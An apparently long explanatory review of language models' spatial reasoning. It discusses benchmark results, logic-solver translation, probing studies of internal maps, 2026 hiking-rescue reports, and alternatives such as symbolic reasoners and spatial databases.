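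Every model that McPheat and colleagues tested became less accurate as the number of sentences increased. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro held up best, but their accuracy dropped markedly at 50 sentences and was approaching the guess rate at 100.

The effect of shuffling differed greatly between models. The prompt for these results contained five solved examples with their sentences in order.

| Sentences to combine | o4-mini, in order | o4-mini, shuffled | GPT-4o, in order | GPT-4o, shuffled |
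|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 86% | 57% | 55% |
| 10 | 80% | 65% | 24% | 20% |
| 20 | 77% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
| 50 | 69% | 16% | 18% | 19% |
| 100 | 39% | 7% | 14% | 16% |

Most of o4-mini's difficulty with a 50-sentence story came from working out which sentence came next. GPT-4o did badly even when the sentences were already in order.

The scores in other languages are less reliable. In Swedish, GPT-4o got 82% of single-sentence questions right, against 99% in English, and o4-mini got only 30%. One of the solved examples in the Swedish prompt puts an object in the upper left corner instead of the lower left, as in the English, which makes the example's answer wrong. The guarantee of correct questions therefore doesn't extend to the Swedish version, though a single bad translation can't explain o4-mini's 30%.

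### A rule missing from the prompt

StepGame and DecompSR both assume that every step has the same length, but their plain prompts don't include this assumption, so many of the questions can't be answered from the text alone.

In one *DecompSR* story, XIG is at XJE's 6 o'clock, and XEL is "upper and slightly to the right" of XIG. The task is to give XEL's position relative to XJE. If both steps have the same length, XEL ends up level with XJE, so the expected answer is "right". DeepSeek R1 answered "upper-right", which is marked wrong. Without the assumption of equal lengths, though, XEL could be above XJE, level with it or below it, as in the composition of NE and S.

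Counting the possible two-sentence stories gives an estimate of how much this matters. A walk that doesn't return to its start can combine the eight directions in 56 ways. In 32 of them the answer follows from the words, and in the other 24 there are three possible answers. A perfect reasoner who didn't know the rule and guessed among the three would therefore average 71%.

Many models scored close to that. With two sentences instead of one, GPT-4o fell from 99% to 60%, o1 from 98% to 65% and DeepSeek R1 from 99% to 67%. McPheat and colleagues say the scores drop suddenly because reasoning only begins with the second sentence. The missing rule could account for much of the drop. But o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini scored 76% to 83%, better than the perfect reasoner would. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro very probably did too, since they held up well on much longer chains. These models may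 have inferred the rule from the solved examples, because some of the answers depend on it.

The rule also affects how to interpret o1's results on longer chains. o1 got only 4% right at ten sentences, far below chance, because it increasingly replied that the story didn't contain enough information. McPheat and colleagues count these replies as errors, since their logic program finds exactly one answer to every question. But that program includes the rule about equal steps, and without the rule o1's reply is usually correct.

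The guided prompts for GPT-4 did include the rule for how far each relation moves an object. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adding this missing rule rather than from the guidance.

### Translating the text for a logic solver

A language model can also leave the reasoning to a logic solver. The model translates each sentence into a formal statement, such as down("J", "O") for "J is at O's 6 o'clock", and the solver places the objects on a grid to find the answer.

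Li and colleagues reached 100% on the corrected StepGame in this way, but without a language model. Their translator was a program that compared each sentence with known templates, so it would fail on any new wording. When GPT-3 Davinci translated the sentences instead, 998 of 1,000 answers were right. In one of the two errors, it translated "between 2 and 3" on a clock face as "right" when the expected translation was "upper-right".

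Translation also helped on *DecompSR*. With a solver, GPT-4o got about 90% of the ten-sentence stories right, compared with 21% on its own, but with 100 sentences it got only about 20%. The errors came from the translations, since the solver answered everything correctly when McPheat and colleagues gave it perfect ones.

Longer stories are harder to translate because every sentence on the path matters. If the model leaves one out, the chain breaks and the solver finds no answer. If it turns "A is to the left of B" into left(B, A), the solver usually finds a wrong answer. If it invents a statement, the solver can find several contradictory answers. Smaller models more often made syntax errors, such as omitting the mark that ends a statement, and one such error stops the whole program.

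### How small errors add up

If a model translates each sentence correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole story of k sentences right with probability pᵏ. With an error rate of 1% per sentence, it gets nearly all short stories right but most long ones wrong.

| Sentences to combine | 1% error per sentence, independent | GPT-4o with solver | o4-mini with solver |
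|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 20 | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 | 61% | 60% | 70% |
| 100 | 37% | 20% | 50% |

The comparison is rough because the published scores are rounded to the nearest 10 points and half the stories contained extra sentences. Even so, the simple formula fits GPT-4o's scores well between 10 and 50 sentences.

StepGame's program picked a template at random for each sentence, so it is safe to assume that faults in different sentences are independent. At a fault rate of 7.6% per sentence, 54.8% of ten-sentence stories should contain at least one fault, and 54.3% did.

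For the models, the assumption fails on both the shortest and the longest stories. GPT-4o got 90% of one-sentence stories right, so the assumption predicts 35% for ten-sentence stories, but the model got 90% of those right too. Most of its errors on the shortest stories must have come from something that doesn't repeat with every sentence. At 100 sentences it did worse than its score at 50 predicts, so its error rate per sentence seems to rise in very long stories. GPT-3 Curie, the smallest translator that Li and colleagues tried, improved with length, from 46% on one sentence to 61% on ten.

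Assuming that errors are independent predicts accuracy even less well when a model does the reasoning itself. With sentences in order, o4-mini got 89% of two-sentence stories right. If every further sentence carried the same risk of error, it would get 35% of ten-sentence stories right, but it got 80%. A misunderstanding such as the missing rule about equal steps affects the whole story rather than adding a new risk of error with each sentence.

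Errors can also cancel out or leave the final answer unchanged. Suppose a chain ends four steps to the right and three steps up. A model that mistakes one "right" for "up" arrives at three steps to the right and four up, but still gives the correct answer, "upper-right".

How a user divides up a story could therefore affect accuracy. McPheat and colleagues had the models translate each story in one pass. If GPT-4o translated 100 sentences in ten batches, and each batch succeeded 90% of the time, it would get the whole story right about 35% of the time instead of 20%.

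## Whether models hold an internal map

In tests by Fulman and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the correct latitudes of Portland and Toronto, yet wrongly placed Toronto farther north. Such answers don't show whether the model has some kind of internal map or only a collection of separate facts, so researchers also examine its internal activity. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in dozens of successive layers before it predicts the next token. Anyone with a copy of the model can record these numbers, but the leading companies don't release their best models, so most of this research uses small open models from 2024 or earlier.

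### Reading coordinates with a linear probe

A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts some property, here a place's location, from a model's activations. Building one takes four steps:

1. Give the model a place name, such as "Caspian Sea", and record the activations at one layer for the last token of the name. In the smallest Llama 2 model, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Do the same for thousands of other places with known coordinates.
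3. Find the weights that make a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers come as close as possible to the latitude, and a second set of weights for the longitude.
4. Apply the weights to places left out of step 3, and compare the predictions with the true coordinates.

Step 3 fits the probe without changing the language model. It minimises ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where A holds the activations, Y the coordinates and W the probe's weights. The last term penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the training places.

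The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that predicts the average location every time. It is negative if the predictions are worse than that.

The first well-known result came from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They probed the Llama 2 models with three sets of places, including cities, lakes and buildings, and got these R² scores:

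| Places in | Number of places | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| The United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A more flexible, non-linear probe raised the largest model's world score only to 0.926. Adding a question about latitude and longitude before the name made little difference, so the model seems to produce this information whether or not the prompt asks for it.

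The resulting map is still coarse. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the experiment with Llama 2 7B and found a median error of about 760 kilometres, nearly the distance from San Diego to Reno. The probe also assigns each place a single point, which is enough to work out directions and distances but not borders. For example, two points can't show that Lesotho borders South Africa but isn't part of it.

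### From coordinates to a world model

A world model, in this debate, is an internal representation of how things in the world are arranged or behave, as opposed to statistics about words. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have "basic ingredients" of one. A stronger argument, that the models have a working map, needs three premises:

1. A linear probe can read coordinates from the activations, even for places it was not fitted to.
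2. It can do so because the model itself arranges places by their position.
3. The model uses this arrangement when it answers questions about places.

The probing results show that coordinates can be read from the model's internal activations. They are much weaker evidence that the model arranges places by position, and they don't test whether it uses such an arrangement.

### What the probe may add

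If a model records only which country each place is in, a probe could still score well by assigning each country a latitude and longitude. The map would then come from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised this problem and fitted probes with one country left out at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places' predictions that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. With Llama 2 70B, the share was 7% normally and 16% for places in a left-out country. Random predictions would give 50%. The probes usually put the left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for a map, because features for larger regions, such as "Slavic-speaking Europe", could produce the same result.

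Barenholtz showed that a high score on the world data proves little about whether a model holds an internal map. Predicting the average coordinates of each place's country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, while Llama 2 7B scored 0.88 on both. Within countries, the correlation between the model's predicted and true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

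Country labels can't be the whole explanation, though. The probes also did well on the American places, which are all in one country, although state labels could play the same role there. Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama's activations that country membership could predict, and fitted a new probe to the rest. The correlations within countries then rose to 0.55 and 0.53. The original probe had probably been fitted mostly to differences between countries, so it missed some of the model's information about positions within them.

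Researchers can also look for spatial patterns in a model without fitting anything to coordinates. De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025), in *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, gave Mistral 7B place names from Britain, Italy and the United States and measured spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to produce similar activations. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Of 32,768 features, 67 had a spatial pattern. A small share is expected because most features of a general language model have nothing to do with geography. But a feature that is active across northern Italy could be part of a map or just a label for the region.

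### What word statistics can supply

Coordinates may also be readable because neighbouring places appear in similar texts. Barenholtz tested this with static word vectors, an older technique that gives every word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The vectors involve no processing of the prompt. Barenholtz fitted the same kind of probe to them and to two language models:

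| Source of the numbers | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The vectors of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and those of southern places were closer to "dengue". No single one of these words gives a location, but together they narrow it down. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation: if a continuous quantity such as position influences which words occur together, a linear probe can recover that quantity from vectors learned from those words.

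Barenholtz concludes that the article vectors match Pythia at predicting coordinates. Their R² scores do match, but a few very large errors can dominate R², and Pythia's median error is only half that of the article vectors. The language models evidently add precision, but that precision may not amount to a map. When Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data, every probe did worse than predicting the average location. A probe can usually estimate a left-out country's position from its neighbours, but a left-out continent has few or none.

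A model could rely on word statistics and still have a map. A table of distances between towns contains enough information to draw a map of them, and text could supply something similar. The results undermine the claim that a model must have gone beyond word statistics if a probe can read coordinates from it. They don't show that the model lacks a usable layout. The best way to test for one is to change the layout inside the model and see whether its answers change.

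### Changing the internal location

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the name of a city and asked for its country. Partway through the calculation, they altered the model's activations for the city so that a probe would read a more accurate or less accurate location.

Making the location less accurate lowered the share of correct answers by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero, while making it more accurate raised the share by less than 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, but it was getting only about half the countries right. If it had been working out the country from the location, a better location should have corrected some of those errors. The large drop is also ambiguous, because pushing activations far enough from their normal values can disrupt almost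 any answer.

A more specific test changed Tokyo's location to Buenos Aires in GPT-Neo's internal representation. This time, a separate classifier predicted the country from the model's last layer. Its scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and its score for Japan fell, but not enough to change the prediction. Location therefore somewhat influenced the result, but other information about Tokyo outweighed it.

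Editing a model's activations can also change a number in its answer. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a few directions in Llama 2 13B's activations that predicted the latitudes and longitudes it would output, along with other properties such as birth years. In one example, pushing the activations further along such a direction changed the model's answer for Karl Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1929 and then to 1957.

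In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 3 8B could recall latitudes but was poor at comparing them. With the best of ten prompts, the model gave 72% of latitudes correctly to the whole degree, and a probe could predict latitude with an R² above 0.8. The researchers then kept only the places whose latitude the model had got right and asked it which of two was further north. Its best score was 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Pushing the activations along the latitude direction changed its answers only slightly more often than pushing them in a random direction.

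The abstract says that the results held for all the properties tested, but the effect was clear only for birth and death years. For latitude, the experiment is better evidence that the model stores the information without using it. The 56% may slightly understate the model's performance, because the expected answer to the paper's sample question is wrong. It puts Cairo north of Jerusalem, but Jerusalem is almost two degrees further north.

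Experiments on distance are at an earlier stage. In *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B unfinished sentences that described each of 249 British towns as "near" another city or a stated distance from one. Copying activations from the "near" version into the version with a distance had the strongest effect in the early layers, at the end of the number, and the effect was generally larger for distances of hundreds of miles. The experiment helps show where the model processes a distance, but the researchers didn't measure whether the cities the model named were really that far away.

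### A small model of Manhattan

The clearest evidence on whether models use an internal map comes from Vafa and colleagues (2024), who trained models only on sequences of turns through Manhattan's streets. The best model chose a legal turn 99% of the time, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes was full of impossible connections. They concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the real map.

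Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations and reached the opposite conclusion. They found representations of the intersections and of the streets joining them, as well as a "compass" that held the direction of the destination. Then they changed each part:

- Moving the model's internal position to an intersection next to the destination made it choose the turn that would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one test for 99.3% of the intersections they could test.
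- Turning the compass made the model's route follow the new direction.
- Removing the compass left its turns legal but made it much worse at reaching distant destinations.

The model made impossible turns mostly because it lost track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and on long, unusual routes the signal for the true position could become too weak to stand out. In the most common kind of failure, strengthening that signal cut the probability the model gave to impossible turns by 75%.

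A right or wrong answer therefore doesn't prove whether a model has a map. Training on text-like sequences can produce a working map, as it did in the Manhattan model, but a general language model has far more to learn than one street network and may not develop anything comparable.

### Layouts built from a described route

A model may also have to build a layout from the prompt. Yamada, Bao and colleagues described walks in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) on which the walker finds an object at every stop and then returns to an earlier one. For example, you start at an apple, go up to a banana, right to an orange, down to a grape, and then left. The model has to name the object you find there, which is the apple.

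GPT-4 had to answer without any explanation. On walks of eight steps, its accuracy depended heavily on the shape of the space:

| Shape | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 69% | 90% |
| Ring | 22% | 78% |
| Triangular grid | 20% | 58% |
| Hexagonal grid | 5% | 41% |

Random guessing among the objects on the route would score 12.5%. GPT-4 scored below that on the hexagonal grid because it often named the first object on the route. Turning the square grid by 45 degrees barely changed GPT-4's score, so the two straight axes seem to matter more than the words "up" and "right". Yamada and colleagues suggest that square grids are more common in training text, as tables, city blocks and programming exercises.

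The ring is the most revealing case because it requires only adding steps and restarting from zero after a full circle, which is simpler than tracking two directions. GPT-4's success on squares therefore probably reflected a familiar skill rather than a general ability to build layouts.

The model's mistakes on the square grid suggest some sense of the layout. When the prompt listed a three-by-three grid row by row, the wrong answers clustered at objects three or six places from the correct one in the list, which put them one or two rows directly above or below it in the grid. A model that treated the grid as a plain list would not be expected to favour those objects. But the model tested could also make these mistakes if it had learned that "down" means three places further on in the list, without representing the grid as a whole.

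Models can struggle with hexagons even when they write out their reasoning. In a later test, *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (2024), a model answered 8% of the hexagon questions correctly when it wrote out its reasoning and 61% when it drew the route. The *DecompSR* results for GPT-5 showed that newer models handle much longer walks on square grids, but those walks don't test other shapes.

Researchers have also begun to look inside models for the spatial layouts that a text describes. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) used probes to decode these layouts from the activations, including layouts described in freer wording and in other languages. Changing the activations along the probes' directions raised or lowered the probability of the correct word, most strongly in the middle layers. This is better evidence of an internal map than decoding alone, because the change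 affected the model's output.

### What would show that a model uses a map

Beckmann and colleagues take two conditions from philosophy, that the internal structure has to match the structure of the world and that the model has to exploit it. Linear probes mainly test the first condition. To test the second, an edit to the internal structure should produce the specific new answer the map predicts, because an edit that only makes answers worse could be doing general damage. Edits of the same size in random directions should have much less effect.

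The test should also separate a place's location from everything else the model associates with its name. Barenholtz suggests using places whose location conflicts with those associations. A prompt could, for instance, put a fictional village with an Italian name in northern Norway. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes leaving whole regions out of a model's geographic training and then asking it to describe locations there.

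Editing a model's internal longitude for Reno would be a good test of whether the model uses coordinates or state labels. Moving Reno five degrees east would put it east of San Diego but still in Nevada. A model that uses coordinates should then change its answer for Reno's direction from San Diego, from north-west to north-east, but not its answer about which state Reno is in. A model that relies on state labels should change neither answer.

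## When a measured gap is a reason not to rely on a model

A low benchmark score doesn't settle whether someone should use a model for a particular job. Getting from the score to a decision takes an argument with four premises:

1. The model gets questions of this kind wrong at a known rate.
2. The real task resembles the test.
3. Nobody would notice the errors.
4. A better method is available.

The argument also assumes that the errors matter. A 5% error rate does almost no harm in a pub quiz, but suppose a planner asks a model with that error rate whether each of 200 building plots touches a protected wetland. If colleagues catch half of the ten wrong answers, five remain, and at $1,000 each they cost $5,000. In general, the expected loss per question is e · u · L, where e is the chance of a wrong answer, u is the chance that nobody notices it, and L is the loss it then causes.

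### An average and a single answer

GPT-5.2 got 92.1% of the *QSTRBench* questions right on its high reasoning setting, but that is not the chance that its next answer is right. Someone who asks it for the RCC-8 neighbours of partial overlap (PO) could look up any of these scores:

| Group that contains the question | Share GPT-5.2 got right |
|---|---|
| All questions | 92.1% |
| Questions about space | 86.1% |
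| RCC-8 questions | 95.0% |
| RCC-8 neighbourhood questions | 54.2% |
| This question, asked three times | 0% |

Statisticians call the choice among these groups the reference class problem. A large group gives a precise average but mixes easy questions with hard ones, while a small group is more like the question at hand but has few answers to average. Even three correct answers to the same question are weak evidence, since a model that was right only 37% of the time would get three in a row right about once in 20 attempts.

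Repeating a question adds some information. GPT-5.2's results on RCC-22, 78% right on average and 67% right every time, put a lower limit on how far a user could trust three matching answers:

- Over three runs, GPT-5.2 gave 1,230 correct answers to the 528 questions.
- It got about 354 questions right every time, which accounts for 1,062 of those answers.
- The other 168 correct answers are spread over 174 questions, with at most two for each, so at least 84 of these questions had both right and wrong answers.
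- That leaves at most 90 questions that it always got wrong.
- Three matching answers are therefore right at least 354 times out of 444, or 80% of the time.

In the worst case, agreement is hardly better evidence than a single answer. It is probably stronger evidence than that, because the worst case assumes that GPT-5.2 repeated the same wrong answer on all 90 questions. Disagreement is more useful, because on at least 84 questions it would have shown a user who asked three times that something was wrong.

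Taking the most common of several answers works well for occasional errors. In INDU, the system for periods of time and their lengths, GPT-5.2 made nine errors on 625 composition questions over three runs, with no more than one on any question, so a majority vote would have removed all nine. A vote would not have helped with the 24 RCC-22 compositions that GPT-5.2 got wrong every time. On the RCC-8 neighbours of TPPi, where only one answer in three was right, it could have rejected the correct answer.

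Paying for more reasoning is another possible remedy. Cohn and Blackwell spent $49.82 per run on GPT-5.2 at its default setting, which scored 89%, and $77.28 at high effort. High effort therefore cost 4.3 cents per question instead of 2.8, which is roughly 50 cents more for each additional correct answer. On the composition questions, the extra effort halved the number of wrongly added relations, from about 493 to 245 per run, but omitted relations, the more dangerous kind of error, fell only from 152 to 138. On RCC-5, the share of questions that GPT-5.2 got right in all three runs fell from 97% to 91%, a difference of only two questions.

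### How far the real task resembles the test

A score applies to the model version, service and question wording that were tested. GPT-5.1 scored far below the versions before and after it, so a user whose app switches versions can't assume that the old error rate still applies. Cohn and Blackwell could not get Grok 4 to answer one RCC-22 question through an intermediary company, despite several attempts, and had to use xAI's own interface. They also acknowledge that they worded each description of a calculus in only one way, whereas users' wording varies.

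Real requests also tend to combine spatial relations with other matters. A hiker who asks for the shortest way to a valley wants a safe route, but tests of directions, borders and distances include almost nothing about how steep the ground is. A model could score 100% on all of those tests and still give dangerous advice. For the same reason, bad hiking advice alone is not evidence that a model reasons badly about space.

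### The hiking rescues of 2026

In 2026, several news reports blamed chatbots for mountain rescues, but most of the errors had little to do with where places are.

In July, a helicopter evacuated two Lithuanian hikers from the Tatra mountains in Poland. According to Lrytas' *Lietuvių žygis kalnuose baigėsi gelbėjimo operacija* (2026), they wanted a shortcut to the Five Ponds Valley, and an AI chatbot directed them over a traverse called Świnicka Ławka. Mehrotra (2026), in *ChatGPT's hiking advice left two hikers stranded on a mountain in Poland*, identifies the chatbot as ChatGPT. The traverse was too hard for the hikers, but the rescuers did not report that it led the wrong way, so the chatbot's mistake may well have been about the difficulty of the route rather than its geography.

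At the end of August, three novice hikers got stranded on Mount Shasta in California, according to ABC News' *3 hikers who say they used AI to plan trip rescued* (2026). They told the sheriff's office that they had relied heavily on Google's Gemini for information about the route and what to pack. They reached the summit at about 7 p.m., seven hours after the recommended time for turning back, and lost the route while descending in the dark. The sheriff's office called the use of AI a "critical misstep", but the only specific error it attributed to Gemini was advising them to bring far too little food and water.

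Accounts conflict over the role of Anthropic's Claude in a rescue in British Columbia on October 4. In *Teenager Rescued After Using Claude AI to Plot Route*, Haro (2026) wrote that Claude had mapped a route from Grouse Mountain to Crown Mountain for a 16-year-old hiker and sent him far off course. He ended up at the foot of a climbing route called Widowmaker Arete. Two days later, in *Teen Hiker Rescued in British Columbia Says AI Isn't to Blame*, Haro (2026) reported the hiker's account that he had spent three days planning with Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails, had used Claude mostly to decide what to pack, and had taken a wrong turn onto an unmarked route.

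InternetUA's *16-річний хлопець довірився ШІ та застряг на краю прірви* (2026), which retells an interview from *The New York Times*, gives Claude a larger part in planning the route. But it attributes the wrong turn to a lack of landmarks and quotes the hiker calling it his own mistake. If Claude described the route correctly and he missed a turn, the model's spatial reasoning did not fail. Checking this would require the text of the conversation, which none of these accounts reproduces.

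Peterson (2026) reports in *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* that Forest Service staff met a man at a Mount Shasta trailhead whose AI-generated map showed prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. This was the clearest spatial error, and the case did not involve a rescue. Staff also met a camper who had pitched a tent near a "No Camping" sign and insisted that AI had told her she could.

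| Case | Reported problem | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Tatra mountains, rescue | A shortcut that was too hard for the hikers | Terrain difficulty |
| Mount Shasta, rescue | Too little food and water, then a descent in the dark | Supplies and timing |
| Crown Mountain, rescue | A wrong turn, with Claude's role in dispute | Probably the hiker's navigation |
| Mount Shasta, camper | A tent where camping was forbidden | False or outdated fact about the rules |
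| Mount Shasta, map | Features on the wrong side of a mountain | Spatial relation |

Only one of the five cases clearly involves a spatial relation, and even that one may be weak evidence about the models in text-based tests, because an image generator could have drawn the map.

We can't calculate an error rate from these stories either, because nobody counts the trips that went well. The superintendent of Grand Teton National Park told Peterson that the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information had risen from zero to 26%, but rescues have not visibly increased. The Mount Shasta office handles about a dozen a year and expected 2026 to be average. Wyoming had recorded 312 search-and-rescue calls by late October, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in all of 2024. Peterson presents this as a decrease, though more than two months of the year remained. The figures are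 too rough to rule out a small effect in either direction.

### Which errors people notice

Some wrong answers are obvious. In INDU, models answered 174 times with "D>", a nonexistent relation that would mean one period happens during another and lasts longer than it. Kimi K2 failed to name a valid relation in seven of its 99 answers about STAR, the system of numbered direction sectors, and once stopped without an answer after a long attempt at trigonometry. Anyone who knows the list of relations, or has a program that checks answers against it, can catch these errors.

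Better models make fewer obvious errors, but the errors that remain can still be hard to find. For example, GPT-5.1 used "D>" 27 times, while GPT-5.2 never did. But when GPT-5.2 leaves EQ out of the neighbours of PO, it still lists three valid relations, and a user who expects a short list has no reason to look for a fourth.

Whether to rely on a model also depends on how well the reader knows the place. The climbing rangers at Mount Shasta could see that the map was wrong because they knew the mountain. People usually ask a chatbot about places they don't know, so they are less able to spot a mistake. Nick Meyers, who runs the rangers' programme, gave the three stranded hikers credit for trying to prepare, but told Peterson he thought "they kind of turned their brains off."

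An error is more likely to be caught when a later step depends on the answer and would fail if it were wrong. If a model gives a delivery driver the wrong side of a street, the driver finds out on arrival. If it wrongly says that a plot of land lies outside a flood zone, the owner may not find out until there is a flood.

### Symbolic reasoners as an alternative

For questions about formal relations, the free programs GQR and SparQ have for years been a better method than a language model. They would get every correctly translated *QSTRBench* question right, partly because Cohn and Blackwell took the benchmark's answers on compositions and converses from the tables in these two programs, apart from removing one relation to get RCC-22 from a related system. But the tables are short, and researchers have used those for the better-known systems for decades. If a table contains an error, anyone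 can find it, correct it once and get the right answer every time afterwards, whereas there is no equally simple way to correct a language model's answer to a single question.

A symbolic reasoner does more than look up compositions. It can take a whole set of statements and apply the same rule to every three regions:

R(x, z) ← R(x, z) ∩ (R(x, y) ∘ R(y, z))

The set of relations still possible between x and z shrinks to those that the route through y also allows. The program repeats this until nothing changes. Take four statements about a building site and two invented districts:

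- The site is a tangential proper part (TPP) of Northfield.
- Northfield borders Southfield (EC).
- The site borders a lake (EC).
- The lake lies inside Southfield, clear of its edge (NTPP).

The statements about Northfield imply that the relation between the site and Southfield is DC or EC, as it is between Bavaria and Germany's neighbours. The statements about the lake imply that it is PO, TPP or NTPP, because land that touches the lake from outside must be partly in Southfield. No relation is in both sets, so at least one of the statements is false. A symbolic reasoner always detects this contradiction, but a language model may miss it and answer from whichever statements it combines first.

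The programs also have limits. When many statements each allow several relations, deciding whether they can all be true together is at least NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every such problem. But the programs are faster on single compositions, where they only have to look up one cell of a table. DeepSeek's slowest model in the benchmark took a median of 226 seconds per question. Cohn and Blackwell warn that such delays could make large reasoning models impractical in systems that must respond in real time.

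The main objection to replacing a language model with a solver is that a solver can't read free text. Someone has to translate "the site backs onto the lake" into EC(site, lake), which requires deciding that "backs onto" means contact without overlap. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge that a logic program would be fast and reliable but unable to cope with different ways of phrasing a question. A solver is therefore an alternative for a company that asks thousands of questions in a fixed form, but not really for a person with one question in plain English and no training in these notations.

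### Spatial databases as an alternative

A spatial database answers questions about real places from stored outlines. In PostGIS, a widely used extension to the PostgreSQL database, this query lists the American states that touch New Mexico:

```
SELECT b.name
FROM states AS a JOIN states AS b ON ST_Touches(a.geom, b.geom)
WHERE a.name = 'New Mexico';
```

With accurate outlines, the answer is Arizona, Colorado, Oklahoma, Texas and Utah, which touches only at the Four Corners. A user who wants only states that share a stretch of border can replace the test with `ST_Relate(a.geom, b.geom, 'F***1****')`, in which the 1 requires the boundaries to meet along a line. The user has to choose between the two meanings of "border", and the database then applies that choice to every state.

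A spatial database can still give wrong answers. If two agencies drew the same border separately, their outlines may leave gaps of a few metres, and the database will treat two neighbours as not touching. If a boundary has moved since the data was collected, the answer will be out of date. These errors come from the data, so they tend to affect many queries in the same way, and a person can find them by inspecting the outlines.

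| | Language model | Symbolic reasoner | Spatial database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A question in words | Relations in formal notation | Outlines or coordinates |
| Best suited to | Interpreting a request | Working out what follows from known relations | Finding relations between mapped places |
| Same answer every time | No | Yes | Yes, until the data changes |
| Typical error | A plausible wrong answer | A correct deduction from a wrong translation | A correct calculation on poor data |

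The Tatra hikers could not have learned from either alternative whether they could manage the traverse. A guidebook's grading or a person who knows the route is a better source for that. The Siskiyou County sheriff's office advises calling the local ranger station before climbing Mount Shasta and warns against relying only on phones or GPS devices.

### When the model operates the software

A language model can also read the request and leave the calculation to mapping software. The gains can be very large, as they were for GPT-6 Luna on *LimoBench*. But the model still has to work out which data the request needs before the software can run.

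*GeoFitBench-LLM* (Vahdat, Badard and Lamontagne, 2026) tested this step separately. One of its 48 requests is to find hospitals in Montreal within 300 metres of main roads, then the neighbourhoods that contain those hospitals, then the schools in those neighbourhoods. The model has to list the datasets needed and specify details such as the area, the dates and the type of data, but it doesn't have to find the schools. Another language model then compares the list with the researchers' own.

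The requests have three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, the user more or less names the dataset. In the next level, the user states only a goal, and the model must infer what data would serve it. The hardest requests concern things that no dataset records directly, so the model must know what is needed to estimate them. Of the 48 requests, 21 test spatial and temporal relations, and 27 test the interpretation of wording, such as abbreviations and ambiguous place names.

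| Model | All datasets identified, of 48 | Space and time, of 21 | Wording, of 27 | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 32 | 11 | 21 | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 26 | 13 | 13 | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 12 | 79.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 23 | 11 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 | 9 | 10 | 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 15 | 7 | 8 | 58.7% |
| Gemma 3n | 11 | 4 | 7 | 47.8% |

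GPT-5.4 identified all the necessary datasets for 54.17% of the requests, and its reasoning version did so for 66.67%. The whole gain came from interpreting wording, where the reasoning version got eight more requests right. It got two fewer right on space and time, but that difference is small enough to be chance.

The scores with partial credit are much higher than the strict ones, so the stronger models usually found most of the data. Whether that is good enough depends on which data is missing or wrong. A user will notice if the neighbourhood boundaries are missing, because the analysis can't run without them. But the analysis will still run with hospital data from the wrong year, so the user may not notice the error.

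All the models became less reliable on average as the requests left more to infer. The weakest areas included comparing places or periods, matching data to the right dates, and working out which place or boundary a name referred to. Each of these categories contains only three requests, so the ranking is tentative. The models also had minimal instructions and no solved examples, and a user who could ask follow-up questions might get better results.

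The Montreal request shows which errors software removes:

| Possible error | Does software prevent it? | Would the user notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalculating the distance from a hospital to a road | Yes | |
| Overlooking a hospital that is in the data | Yes | |
| Leaving out the neighbourhood boundaries | No | Yes, because the analysis stops |
| Treating 300 as degrees instead of metres | Not always | Probably, because every hospital would qualify |
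| Measuring from schools to roads instead of from hospitals | No | Probably not |
| Using an old list of hospitals | No | Probably not |

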